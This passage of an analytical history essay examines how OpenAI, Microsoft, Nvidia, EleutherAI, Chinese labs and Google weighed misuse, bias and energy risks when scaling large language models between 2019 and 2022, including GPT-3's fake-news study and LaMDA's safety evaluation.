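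But Hao does not describe anyone setting out what GPT-3 might do, to whom, or how likely it was. The person making the argument was also the person who would lead the run. Under that argument, the more dangerous a large model looks, the more valuable a head start becomes, so a study showing that bigger models were more harmful than expected would have been a reason to go faster. The smaller steps that some colleagues preferred could have turned up a reason to stop, though as Hao reports it, they were concerned more with good science than with harm.

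Evidence against the argument's assumptions could have defeated it. One was that someone else would soon build such a model anyway. Hao doubts this and concludes that other companies did not put unlimited money into scaling until OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

The argument also assumed that OpenAI could get ahead without leading others to follow. Yet its researchers published the scaling laws, which advised using extra compute mainly to make models larger, and then the GPT-3 paper, which confirmed that this worked. Connor Leahy, the student who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane that before GPT-3 researchers had considered scaling "a very silly thing to do", which had usefully slowed progress, and that OpenAI "just torched all of that". He called this potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. Leahy was himself helping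 to build an open counterpart to GPT-3 by then, but Hao's reporting supports his account of GPT-3's effect. She writes that it convinced DeepMind to put more resources into large language models.

Cameron, Shevlane's senior source at OpenAI, called the company's lead "tiny" and expected it to last "a year, at best". OpenAI's lead over people who wanted to give such a model away lasted longer. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the largest open imitation was a ninth of its size. But at least six other developers or partnerships had trained models of the same kind by then, so the lead over well-funded companies was shorter.

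The assumption that failed most plainly was that people who wanted to hold the model back could do so. Amodei argued for building fast and releasing slowly. He ran the training, but Big Technology reports that he did not decide when to release models or how to deploy them. He said those were not things "that you control just by training the models". OpenAI was offering GPT-3 to outside customers within about six months of having it.

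### What OpenAI examined after training

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* has a section on broader impacts, covering misuse, bias and energy. By the time OpenAI wrote that section, the researchers could not realistically have trained the model again. They had found a bug in the program meant to remove benchmark questions from the training text, and they wrote that retraining to fix the error would cost too much. A finding about bias was therefore unlikely to make them retrain the model either.

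The researchers also tested whether people could recognise fake news written by the models. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from the website newser.com and had models of different sizes write an article of about 200 words for each, after showing them three real articles as a guide to style. A program chose the outputs so that nobody could pick the best ones. For each model, around 80 people in the United States read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged whether a human or a machine had written each one. Another group did the same with a deliberately bad control model, to check whether participants were paying attention. Guessing would produce a score of 50 per cent.

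| Model that wrote the articles | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Control (deliberately bad) | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion | 52% |

Readers did no better with longer articles, again scoring 52 per cent in a second test with 12 Reuters stories and generated versions of about 500 words. They did worse than chance on some articles, including a story on a split in the United Methodist Church, for which only 12 per cent of judgements were right. The researchers called GPT-3's ability to write text that people couldn't tell from human writing "a concerning milestone".

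The quiz measured whether people can spot machine-written articles when they are looking for them, not whether the articles change their minds. Ordinary readers, who aren't looking, would presumably be worse at spotting them. The row for 13 billion parameters is the important one for the decision to scale, because OpenAI could have learned most of what it found so concerning from that model, which was a thirteenth the size of GPT-3.

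The researchers analyzed misuse using a standard method from computer security: identifying threats, estimating how likely each is, and combining likelihood with impact. They listed possible misuses including spam, phishing, disinformation, fraudulent essays and abuse of legal processes. The researchers had also continued to watch forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation. They reported that talk about misusing language models rose and fell with press coverage, and that they had found no successful deployment. They consulted professional threat analysts about government-backed groups, on which OpenAI had been unable to say much in 2019. The analysts saw no change in these groups' operations since GPT-2 and thought language models might not yet be worth a serious investment because the models were hard to steer.

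The researchers added that a disinformation program that writes coherent text 99 per cent of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1 per cent, which limits how far anyone can expand it. They expected AI researchers to overcome this limit eventually, and thought malicious groups would then take more interest.

This is a real risk assessment that covers threats, actors and incentives. But almost all of its evidence is about how people responded to GPT-2 after its release, which OpenAI could have collected without a trained GPT-3. OpenAI could have finished the same analysis before the training run and used it to help choose the model's size.

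The bias tests did need a model, though not necessarily the biggest. To study gender, the researchers gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of a male and a female word coming next. The male word was likelier for 83 per cent of the occupations. They summarised the tilt as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{jobs}} \log\frac{P(\text{female} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{male} \mid \text{context})}$$

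where $n$ is the number of occupations and zero would mean no tilt. The average was −1.11, which, if the logarithm is the natural one, makes the male word typically three times as probable. When they wrote "The competent detective was a", and the same for the other jobs, it fell to −2.14, or more than eight times as probable. With "incompetent" it was −1.15, barely different from the neutral wording.

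For race and religion, the researchers generated 800 short passages from each prompt and counted which words appeared. Words near "Black" had the most negative tone in five of the seven models they compared, and the gap in tone between racial groups narrowed only slightly as the models grew. "Violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. However, on a test of identifying whom a pronoun refers to, the full model was the most accurate, and it was the only one that did better with women than with men when the pronoun referred to the person holding the job. The researchers took this as preliminary evidence that larger models are less easily misled by stereotypes.

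*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, describes its analysis of bias as preliminary and expresses the hope that it will motivate further research. It also says that it is important to intervene against bias as well as describe it, but reports no attempt to reduce the biases it found. The paper acknowledges that training took several thousand petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), compared with tens for GPT-2, but notes that the finished model uses little energy, about 0.4 kilowatt-hours for a hundred pages of text. That comparison favours large models only if people use them enough to spread the energy used in training, and nobody could know in May 2020 whether they would.

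The researchers did not name any result that would have led OpenAI to withhold GPT-3 or make its successor smaller. The section is at most a release assessment, if judged by whether its findings could have changed anything. OpenAI soon began selling access to the model.

### A dull paper and a commercial product

GPT-3's developers tried to slow its effect on other laboratories. "We delayed the paper," Cameron told Shevlane, linking this to concerns about artificial general intelligence, though he added that a delay of months "doesn't really count". The wait was tense because a competitor could have published first. Cameron said they deliberately made the paper big and dull. They filled it with graphs and interdisciplinary analysis and gave little prominence to samples of the model's writing, which would have shown its abilities most vividly. They announced it on Twitter, without a blog post.

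Meanwhile, other staff were turning the model into a product. Cameron recalled that around January 2020 researchers built an internal service that let anyone at OpenAI send requests to its larger models, because they had noticed that they discovered more when more colleagues tried the models. People soon realised that the service might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and showing that OpenAI could earn money would help that relationship. In June 2020 OpenAI opened a test version to outside customers as its first commercial product.

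GPT-3 quickly drew attention as a product. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from mid-July 2020 and found that mentions of GPT-3 rose within days from almost none to about 900 every three hours, as early users showed it writing working software. The dull paper had held off this excitement for less than two months. If the paper's tone was a safety measure, as Cameron's account suggests, another part of OpenAI undid it.

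### How training cost helps to control access

Shevlane argues that the product also limited misuse better than the staged release of GPT-2, and that the model's size made this possible by creating what he calls a "compute moat". If training a model costs more than most people can afford, few can make their own copy, and everyone else has to go through the developer's servers. The developer can then decide which uses to allow. This works even without a monopoly, as long as other developers with similar models also control access to them. A single free copy, or a single developer who sells access without conditions, can undermine it.

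GPT-3's size kept users on OpenAI's servers in other ways. The model was too large to run on ordinary hardware, and Leahy put the cost of suitable machines in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. People also had less reason to want a copy, because a few examples in the request were often enough to get interesting results, whereas GPT-2 often had to be fine-tuned.

The API let OpenAI judge applications one at a time, whereas a staged release only let it choose which models to release. Developers had to submit a product for approval before launching it. OpenAI's rules banned political applications, automated posting on social media and uses in sensitive settings such as psychiatry or credit checks. Staff from its policy and safety teams met regularly to discuss difficult cases. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, so programs had to do most of the monitoring. OpenAI had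 built one to detect political text, in case someone used the model for election propaganda.

Controlling access let OpenAI act against some misuse, but not all of it. In April 2021 its monitoring picked up players of the text game AI Dungeon who were generating sexual stories about children, and OpenAI had the game's makers install a filter. Players complained that the crude filter flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", but with an open release OpenAI could not have intervened at all. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, had got a doctoral student with access to run his prompts. For two weeks he published self-help posts by GPT-3 as if a person had written them, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not step in. Porr pointed out that nothing in the text was suspicious. The deception lay in where he posted it and in his not saying that GPT-3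 wrote it, which OpenAI couldn't see from its servers.

Restricting access this way reversed OpenAI's founding idea. In 2015 Altman and Elon Musk told an interviewer that they wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, because they thought many AIs in many hands would stop the occasional bad actor. Shevlane does not claim to know why the company changed course, and he says the compute moat is his interpretation. OpenAI's leaders may have wanted a business, with protection against misuse as a side benefit.

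The idea is a rare argument that a bigger model can be safer than a smaller one, and the evidence on access supports it. Free copies of GPT-2 appeared within months, but nobody had released one of GPT-3 after two years. This protection weakens as hardware gets cheaper, however, and a developer that relies on it has to keep building the largest models it can afford, which pushes it to scale as fast as possible. Restricting access also addresses only the harm that customers cause. An API does not undo the energy use or remove the stereotypes from the weights, and selling GPT-3 to the public increased the pressure on competitors that the dull paper was meant to avoid.

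### The dispute over release and the founding of Anthropic

After GPT-3, the disagreement between Amodei's circle and the rest of the leadership became bitter. It concerned deployment, personnel and how OpenAI presented itself, according to Big Technology. Jack Clark, who had led the analysis of GPT-3's ethical impacts, recalled spending half his time trying to convince others of his group's views. In December 2020 he left OpenAI with Amodei, Amodei's sister Daniela, the researcher Chris Olah and several others, and they founded Anthropic.

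The departing researchers said nothing critical in public at first. Shevlane observed in 2022 that many onlookers nevertheless inferred a conflict between safety and commerce, usually citing the GPT-3 API as the example. Later accounts partly support this inference. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book, Hao writes that Anthropic's founders disagreed with Altman about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation, and that Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal alarmed Amodei. She summarises Amodei's position as accelerating AI development while throttling its adoption, which is the lead-time argument again.

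In 2025 Amodei told Big Technology that a company's leaders must be trustworthy and that working for someone insincere means "contributing to something bad". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships and model releases had since become industry standard, "including at Anthropic". Some people inside OpenAI had seen Amodei's emphasis on safety as a bid to control the company. By 2025 the two sides were commercial rivals with reputations to protect, so neither is a neutral source on what happened in 2020.

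None of the conflicting accounts describes Amodei's group objecting to the training of GPT-3, which they had led. They fell out with their colleagues over who should decide what to do with such a model once it was trained, and whether those people could be trusted. Their new company initially planned to build its own leading language models, adopt safety practices that would pressure others to follow, and publish what it learned, except for the models' core technical details.

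## Nvidia, Microsoft, EleutherAI and developers in Israel, China and South Korea

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2, the chip maker Nvidia described a model of the same design with more than five times as many parameters. OpenAI's restrictions relied on other developers' cooperation, and the number of developers was growing. Some wanted to show what their chips could do, while others wanted a model that anyone could download or one that did not depend on American suppliers.

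### How Nvidia reached 8.3 billion parameters

To get past the memory limit of a single GPU, Shoeybi and colleagues divided the work inside each layer of Megatron-LM among several.

Much of that work consists of multiplying the layer's input, $X$, by a large matrix of parameters, $A$, and then applying a fixed curve called GeLU to every number in the result. If two GPUs each hold half of the matrix's columns, each can finish its half of the result alone:

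$$[Y_1, Y_2] = [\text{GeLU}(XA_1), \text{GeLU}(XA_2)]$$

Splitting this matrix by rows would leave each GPU with only part of every sum. The curve has to be applied to the complete sum, so the GPUs would have to stop and exchange results first. The researchers instead split the next matrix in the layer, which has no such curve after it, by rows. Each GPU can then use the half it has just computed, and the GPUs add up their results once at the end. Attention is easier to divide because each layer runs several separate attention calculations that can go to different GPUs. In all, the GPUs combine results four times per layer, twice while making the prediction and twice while working out the corrections.

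Nvidia split each copy of the model across eight GPUs, with roughly a billion parameters on each, and ran 64 copies at once on different text. BERT's original design got worse as it grew, and the researchers also fixed this by reordering the operations within each layer. They wrote that they wanted to provide "the tools necessary to take another step forward in this trend", meaning the move to models with billions of parameters.

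Nvidia had a commercial interest in that trend. Shevlane notes that its AI research belongs to the part of the company that, according to its head of research, "tries to drive demand for Nvidia products". Google was then giving researchers free time on its competing chips, which for a while were the easiest way to train a model like GPT-2. Megatron-LM's code made it easy to train such models on Nvidia's chips.

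This may explain why Nvidia published the code and kept the weights. Cameron, who attributed the decision to fear of bad publicity, worked at OpenAI, not Nvidia. His colleague Robin told Shevlane that a chip maker gains by making training easy and has less reason to release a trained model. Both explanations could be true, and in either case Nvidia could have made the decision without examining what people might do with the model. Withholding the weights was also a weak precaution against misuse. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who had copied GPT-2, thought that a high school student with enough money could train a similar model using Nvidia's code.

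### Two Microsoft models and two kinds of restriction

Microsoft did publish safety concerns about a much smaller model. In *DialoGPT* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues described a conversational system trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. They used three of GPT-2's model sizes, up to 762 million parameters. Before training, they removed replies containing phrases from a large list of offensive language and excluded many sections of Reddit that were likely to be offensive. They warned that the model could still produce insults and might agree with unethical statements.

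Microsoft's researchers released the model's weights but withheld the decoder, the code for generating replies, "owing to occasional toxic outputs". A decoder picks each next token from the probabilities that the model assigns. The weights can't produce conversation without one, but many decoders were available, and Shevlane found that one of the researchers had linked to other people's versions on the project's own page. Withholding the decoder mainly shifted responsibility to users, since the paper states that "the onus of decoder implementation resides with the user". Microsoft offered a working version, with controls on toxic language, by invitation only.

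Zhang and colleagues' precautions affected the training text and the release, but there is no sign that they affected the model's size. The results also gave little reason to build a larger model, because human judges found the version with 762 million parameters no better than the one with 345 million. Three months later, another group at Microsoft announced a model 22 times as large as the 762-million-parameter version.

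Microsoft described Turing-NLG, a model with 17 billion parameters, in a blog post that BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020) dates to 10 February. Microsoft combined Nvidia's method of splitting layers with its own technique, ZeRO. Developers usually train several copies of a model in parallel, and each copy stores a full set of corrections and running averages. ZeRO instead divides one set among the copies.

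A 17-billion-parameter model needs 340 gigabytes of memory at 20 bytes per parameter, the figure that Smith and colleagues later gave. Four GPUs with 32 gigabytes each have only 128 gigabytes, but ZeRO let Microsoft fit each copy of the model on four GPUs instead of 16. Microsoft trained on 256 GPUs rather than the 1,024 that Nvidia's software alone would have required, so ZeRO lowered the cost barrier as well as the memory barrier.

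Microsoft writes in *Turing-NLG* that it built a model this large because larger models tended to give better results, and because it thought training one big model for many tasks was more efficient than training a new model for each. A larger model also needed fewer hand-labelled examples, which are expensive to collect. Microsoft expected to use the model to summarise documents and emails, help people write in Office and improve chatbots.

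The announcement does not mention misuse or bias, although OpenAI had made both a public issue a year earlier. It comes closest to discussing harm in its comments on accuracy. Microsoft asked people to rate whether the model's answers were factually correct, and acknowledged that it still had no good way to check this automatically. A company wouldn't necessarily publish a risk assessment in a blog post about a technical achievement, but Microsoft also gave no reason for restricting access to a private demonstration, which it offered to a small number of academics for testing and feedback. On the same day it released DeepSpeed, the software library containing ZeRO, to everyone, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft trains world's largest Transformer language model*.

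Cameron, who was in contact with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, told Shevlane that Microsoft withheld the weights because of concerns about the risks of text generation. But Shevlane could not get interviews with the people who built Turing-NLG or DialoGPT. He thinks the companies' internal reviews of papers before publication probably contributed to such decisions. These reviews can stop a release, but they come too late to change the size of the model.

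### Megatron-Turing NLG and the bias its developers expected

In 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia combined their software to train a model of 530 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues again split each layer over eight GPUs, all in one server, where GPUs could exchange data fastest. They also cut the model into 35 stages of three layers each, and each stage passed its results to the next. One copy of the model therefore occupied 280 GPUs and needed 10.6 terabytes of memory, or about 38 gigabytes per GPU.

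An assembly line has a drawback. The last stage has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first stage falls idle while the last ones finish. Dividing each batch of text into small pieces shortens the wait. With $m$ pieces and $p$ stages, the share of time the GPUs spend working is

$$\frac{m}{m+p-1}$$

so 280 pieces and 35 stages give about 89 per cent. The researchers tested the system on as many as 420 servers, which hold twelve copies of the model. They trained it on 270 billion tokens, which implies about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly three times the compute for GPT-3.

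Smith and colleagues wrote that systems such as Nvidia's Selene supercomputer and Microsoft's Azure cloud had enough power to train models with trillions of parameters. Both companies sell or rent machines of this kind, and the paper describes the training system before the model's abilities. The model beat GPT-3 on several tests, so it was not just an advertisement, but training a model of this size also demonstrated both companies' products.

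The developers wrote that, based on earlier work, they had expected "evidence of significant bias in the model", and that their tests confirmed it. Male words were more likely than female ones for 78 per cent of 323 occupations. The distinctive adjectives in the model's descriptions of Black people included "lazy", "immoral" and "animalistic". The descriptions of men and women differed less, with nearly 80 of the 100 most common adjectives the same for both. The developers called the results for ethnicity "clearly unacceptable for deployment" and said that nobody should put the model into production without countermeasures.

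They wrote this after training, but OpenAI had published similar findings about GPT-3 in May 2020, so they very likely expected it. They also listed known countermeasures, including removing or altering biased text in the training data, which a developer has to do before training, but they used none of them. They already ran web pages through an automatic filter that discarded about 80 per cent of the text for poor quality, so filtering at this scale was feasible.

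They argued that a baseline model without countermeasures would help research into reducing bias. This is partly reasonable, because researchers need something to compare an improved model with. But a smaller model could have served as the baseline, and outsiders could not download this one, which weakens the argument. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer knowing about a harm in advance and leaving it to be dealt with at deployment. Smith and colleagues do not describe anyone asking whether the expected bias was a reason to train a smaller model, or to wait until they had a remedy.

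### EleutherAI's argument for an open copy

EleutherAI, the most open project of the period, was started by volunteers. It dates its founding to July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. The year before, Leahy had kept his imitation of GPT-2 private. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI later told the United States Senate that the founders felt OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 was holding back research on the limitations and biases of such models.

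EleutherAI published the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the end of 2020. In 2021 it released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and then GPT-J, with 6 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, followed early in 2022. Anyone could download these models. The group wanted to build a model like GPT-3 and relied on donated computing to get as close as it could.

EleutherAI gave its reasons in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which, unlike most developers' documents, defends building the model as well as releasing it. The essay mentions Wu Dao 2.0, from the summer of 2021, but not Megatron-Turing NLG, from that October, so the group probably wrote it between the two, before finishing GPT-NeoX-20B.

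EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first AI to transform society would be a scaled-up Transformer with no radically new ideas in it. Safety researchers would then need to study large models before these became dangerous. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, requires access to the weights. Some abilities also appear only in large models, so studying small ones would not be enough. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group concluded that models of its size were not "world-endingly dangerous".

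EleutherAI also argued in the essay that withholding models no longer protected anyone. It estimated that OpenAI had done more than 99 per cent of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which revealed that a simple method worked with enough money. The group reasoned that if volunteers could build such a model in their spare time, almost anyone could, and said that several well-funded organisations already had. It guessed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of malicious actors would cause nearly all the harm, and that nobody could keep the technology from them. It regarded disinformation as a problem that long predated language models and that restricting them would not solve. Charging for API access and calling this a contribution to safety looked to the group like "security theatre".

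The argument about research is more persuasive, because an API gives users text and probabilities but does not let them examine or alter the weights. The claim that anyone could build such a model is weaker. GPT-NeoX-20B was a ninth of the size of GPT-3, so the volunteers had not shown that they could match it. Large companies could, but that is a poor reason to assume that a small group of fraudsters could too. The absence of a world-ending disaster also does not rule out lesser harms, such as the abusive stories that OpenAI could detect and filter only because it controlled access to GPT-3.

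Others disputed the idea that open access helps defenders most. A researcher whom Shevlane calls Samwell compared it to claiming that the world would have good defences against nuclear weapons if everyone had been given early nuclear technology. Alexis, a doctoral student at Berkeley, saw the value of letting many researchers explore a model, but said that if they discover that people can misuse it, "at that point, it's too late".

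EleutherAI, a volunteer project to open up large models, also helped the companies it hoped to counterbalance. Microsoft and Nvidia took eleven of the fifteen datasets for their closed model, Megatron-Turing NLG, from EleutherAI's openly available Pile. Those eleven made up about 61 per cent of the text that Smith and colleagues sampled in training. The companies could have collected this text themselves, as they did with the rest, so the Pile probably saved them time more than it made the model possible.

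EleutherAI examined the risks in writing before training its largest model, but the people who examined them also wanted to build it. They said they would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. That limit was remote, at more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and it covered release but not training.

### AI21 and Naver

The Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's release schedule in 2019, although it did not agree with OpenAI about the danger. In a statement that Shevlane quotes, the company doubted that anyone could suppress text generation, or that doing so was the most important way to deal with fake news. It said it was following OpenAI's lead "for now". In 2021 it introduced Jurassic-1, slightly larger than GPT-3, and offered customers access through its own servers.

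The South Korean internet company Naver built HyperCLOVA for the Korean language. EleutherAI listed it with Huawei's PanGu-α and the Beijing Academy's Wu Dao 2.0 as evidence that OpenAI could not keep such models to itself. The list supports the claim that other well-funded organisations could build these models, but it gives little information about what each developer considered before training.

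### China's largest models

Huawei announced PanGu-α in April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, give its size as 207 billion parameters. Huawei's partners were Peking University, the start-up Recurrent AI and Peng Cheng Lab, a government-sponsored laboratory in Shenzhen. They trained the model on 2,048 Huawei processors, and Huawei's researchers stressed that both the hardware and the software were Chinese. Like Nvidia, Huawei had chips to promote, and China's dependence on American suppliers gave it a political reason to build the model as well.

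PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but its team stopped training after 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, and used about a fifth of the compute. Ding and Xiao cite this as evidence that a shortage of computing power was limiting some Chinese models. Alibaba likewise cut the training of its PLUG model from a planned 120 days to 35. So developers did sometimes scale back a run, but the constraint Ding and Xiao identify was a lack of compute.

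The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit sponsored by China's science ministry and the city's government and party committee. In the summer of 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which it said had 1.75 trillion parameters. Foreign reporters described Wu Dao 2.0 as the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao found that it was a series of models, including one that generated images and a language model whose largest version was a sparse model with 198 billion parameters. They know of no paper that clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. Its abilities are therefore hard to judge, and outsiders lack the document in which a developer would normally discuss bias or misuse.

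Some of the component models do have papers. The paper on WenLan 2.0, the part that handled images and text together, came out in October, several months after the announcement. It warned that such models pick up human prejudices and may become better at producing fake news. The academy emphasised rivalry when it argued publicly for large models. In an official video, one of its experts compared training them to an arms race and said that the academy had a duty to release language models under China's leadership.

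### How often Chinese papers discuss harm

Ding and Xiao examined 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022 and found that the papers or official announcements for 12 of them discussed some ethical or governance issue, most often bias, misuse or environmental harm. They were testing an impression, common among observers abroad, that Chinese developers ignored such questions. They quote Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, who remarked that one Chinese paper did not discuss bias or ethics and called this typical of the country's research organisations.

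The count shows that some Chinese researchers raised the subject. It does not establish that they weighed the risks before training, because a paragraph written after the run counts as much as an assessment that could have stopped it. Ding and Xiao caution against taking the papers' rhetoric at face value. The sample also includes image and video models, some of them small. There is no matching count for Western developers, but Microsoft's announcement of Turing-NLG would have been counted as not raising the subject.

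A few of the Chinese papers describe measures that affected training. The server maker Inspur changed the design of its 245-billion-parameter model, Yuan 1.0, partly to reduce emissions. Baidu also cited carbon emissions and used a method that needed less computation for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which has 260 billion parameters. These changes also saved money, so it is hard to tell how much the environment mattered. Both companies still built models larger than GPT-3. Alibaba tried to remove hate speech, terrorist material and pornography from the data for M6-10T, a sparse model with 10 trillion parameters. Because some of this material would always remain, it recommended restricting access to models trained on data not in common public use.

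Access requirements varied even within one organisation. When Ding and Xiao applied to use several models in January 2023, applicants had to describe their background and intended use for both Inspur's API and GLM-130B, a later model that the Beijing Academy helped to build. Neither the academy's Wu Dao platform nor Baidu's had comparable screening. The terms for all four prohibited harmful content.

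The race to build ever larger models slowed in 2022. Ding and Xiao attribute this to DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model whose results suggested that adding training text might improve performance as much as adding parameters.

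## Google: from the open release of BERT to the withholding of Meena and LaMDA

Google's researchers invented the Transformer, and in 2018 and 2019 the company let anyone download its main Transformer language models. In 2019 it also gave outsiders free computing power to copy GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the original. From January 2020 Google withheld some of its own models, which were chatbots and smaller than other models it published.

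### BERT and T5

Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT-1 so that they could compare the two, and used the larger one in an experiment on the effect of size. They tested six versions with 3 to 24 layers, and accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose with size from 77.9 to 86.6 per cent. The larger versions were also better at recognising paraphrases, although that task had only 3,600 labelled examples. The researchers believed they were the first to show convincingly that very large models help even on tasks with so few examples.

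With the released weights, anyone could reproduce every result in the paper within an hour on a single TPU, a chip that Google designs for neural networks. Google had already paid for the expensive part of the work and released the result for free. The paper's main text doesn't discuss social harm. The paper appeared before OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, and BERT, which fills in missing words, is poorly suited to writing propaganda. But the model can still pick up stereotypes from the books and Wikipedia articles it was trained on.

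T5 grew for a similar reason. After comparing many designs and training methods, Raffel and colleagues combined what had worked and trained models of up to 11 billion parameters to get the best scores on standard tests. They described T5 in October 2019, and Google let anyone download it. OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2 that month, though it was one-seventh the size of T5. Even with OpenAI's example before it, Google evidently did not consider size alone a reason to withhold a model.

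### Meena

Three months later, Google announced a chatbot that it did not release. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked whether good conversation required specially designed components or whether they could "simply take an end-to-end model and make it bigger". They built Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, and trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

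The memory on Google's chips limited Meena's size. Each TPU core had 16 gigabytes, and the team used as much of it as possible for parameters, leaving room for only eight training examples at a time. The team also kept the vocabulary to 8,000 word pieces, partly so that a larger model would fit.

Meena's training run was larger than its parameter count suggests. The model trained for 30 days on 2,048 cores and went through its text 164 times, processing about 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half the figure for GPT-3. This estimate is rough, because Meena has separate parts for reading and replying, and each token passes through only one of them. Even so, the run was very large for its time, and it was a sensible point to ask about risks.

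The team judged Meena by how human it seemed. People chatted with it and labelled whether each reply was sensible and whether it was specific. The second label matters because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" still had 70 per cent of its replies labelled sensible. The average of the two percentages was 72 for the basic Meena, 79 after the team improved how it chose replies, and 86 for humans. The best of the other chatbots scored 56.

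These scores closely followed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token. Meena's perplexity was 10.2, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Across versions of the model, perplexity accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the human ratings. Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that human-level conversation might be within reach if they could lower perplexity further, though they weren't sure the trend would continue. This gave Google a quantitative reason to scale up again, based on a score that did not measure harm.

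The paper says little about harm. The team removed messages from the training data if a commercial classifier flagged them as potentially unsafe or offensive, but listed this among several steps to improve the quality of the replies. A short passage headed "Safety Layer" mentions a second filter, which blocked potentially sensitive or toxic replies in the conversations collected for publication. Neither filter affected the model's size. The main text does not discuss what people might do with a convincing chatbot.

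Google explained why it was withholding Meena in a blog post that Shevlane quotes. It called safety and bias "a key focus area for us" and said it was not releasing a public research demonstration because of the challenges they posed. It said it was still weighing the risks and benefits of releasing the weights, and might release them in the coming months to help research. Shevlane could not get interviews with the people who built Meena, so the post is the main evidence of their reasoning. Since Google had already trained the model, the post is evidence at most that it weighed the risks of release.

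Google had released T5, which was four times as large as Meena, so size cannot explain why it withheld Meena. Meena had learned from social media and would talk to people about anything, which made an offensive reply more likely and more embarrassing. Withholding models also hindered research, as Meena's developers had found. To compare Meena with DialoGPT, they had to write a replacement for the decoder that Microsoft had withheld, and they warned that this might have affected the results.

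### GShard and Switch Transformer

While Google held Meena back, its researchers kept looking for ways to make models larger. *GShard* (June 2020) combined two techniques for "giant models": using only part of the network for each input, and having software automatically divide the model among many chips.

Switch Transformer took the first technique further. Fedus and colleagues started from the designs of two smaller T5 models and made training up to seven times as fast with the same computing resources. They also trained trillion-parameter models on the web text collected for T5 and reported a fourfold speed-up over the largest T5. They said these models were meant to advance "the current scale of language models". Scale was therefore partly the goal, though the efficiency gain would have been useful at any size.

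Google eventually released even Switch-C, but it kept its chatbots private, although the largest of them had less than a tenth as many parameters.

### LaMDA and its safety objectives

Several of Meena's developers also worked on LaMDA, a larger chatbot. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) wrote that earlier work, including Meena, had shown a strong correlation between a chatbot's size and its quality. They trained versions with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. Training the largest took nearly 58 days on 1,024 TPUs and used 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3.

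The researchers did examine the run's energy use, estimating that training the largest version took 451 megawatt-hours, about 40% as much as GPT-3, and released about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Training all the versions released less than a twentieth as much carbon dioxide as training GPT-3, mainly because Google's electricity was cleaner. A developer can choose its data centre and chips before a run, so this harm was easier than most to reduce in advance.

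This time the team also measured safety. Thoppilan and colleagues observed that a chatbot can score well for quality and still be unsafe, and they wrote three groups of rules that the chatbot's replies should never break. The first covered direct harm, such as encouraging self-harm, giving medical or financial advice, or revealing personal information that could lead to identity theft. The second covered slurs, stereotypes and other unjust treatment of groups. The third covered dangerous misinformation and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement, including support for a political party.

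Volunteers and paid workers then held 8,000 conversations with a version of LaMDA that had no safety filters. Some talked naturally, some raised sensitive topics, and some tried to provoke unsafe replies. Three people checked each reply against the rules. A reply counted as safe if, for each rule, at least two of them saw no violation.

The team used these labels to train the model to predict whether its own replies were safe. LaMDA wrote several candidate replies, discarded any that its prediction put below a safety threshold, and ranked the rest by

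$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

where each $P$ is the model's estimate of the probability that a person would give the reply that label. The researchers also used the predictions to filter 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue down to 800,000 and trained LaMDA further on those.

Thoppilan and colleagues tested safety on 1,458 turns from hostile conversations that they had kept out of training. Without safety training, larger models were not much safer than smaller ones. Their explanation was that a model that learns to predict its training text will also imitate the unsafe parts. Safety training clearly helped at every size, and combining it with scale improved safety significantly, though the models still fell well short of human workers' results.

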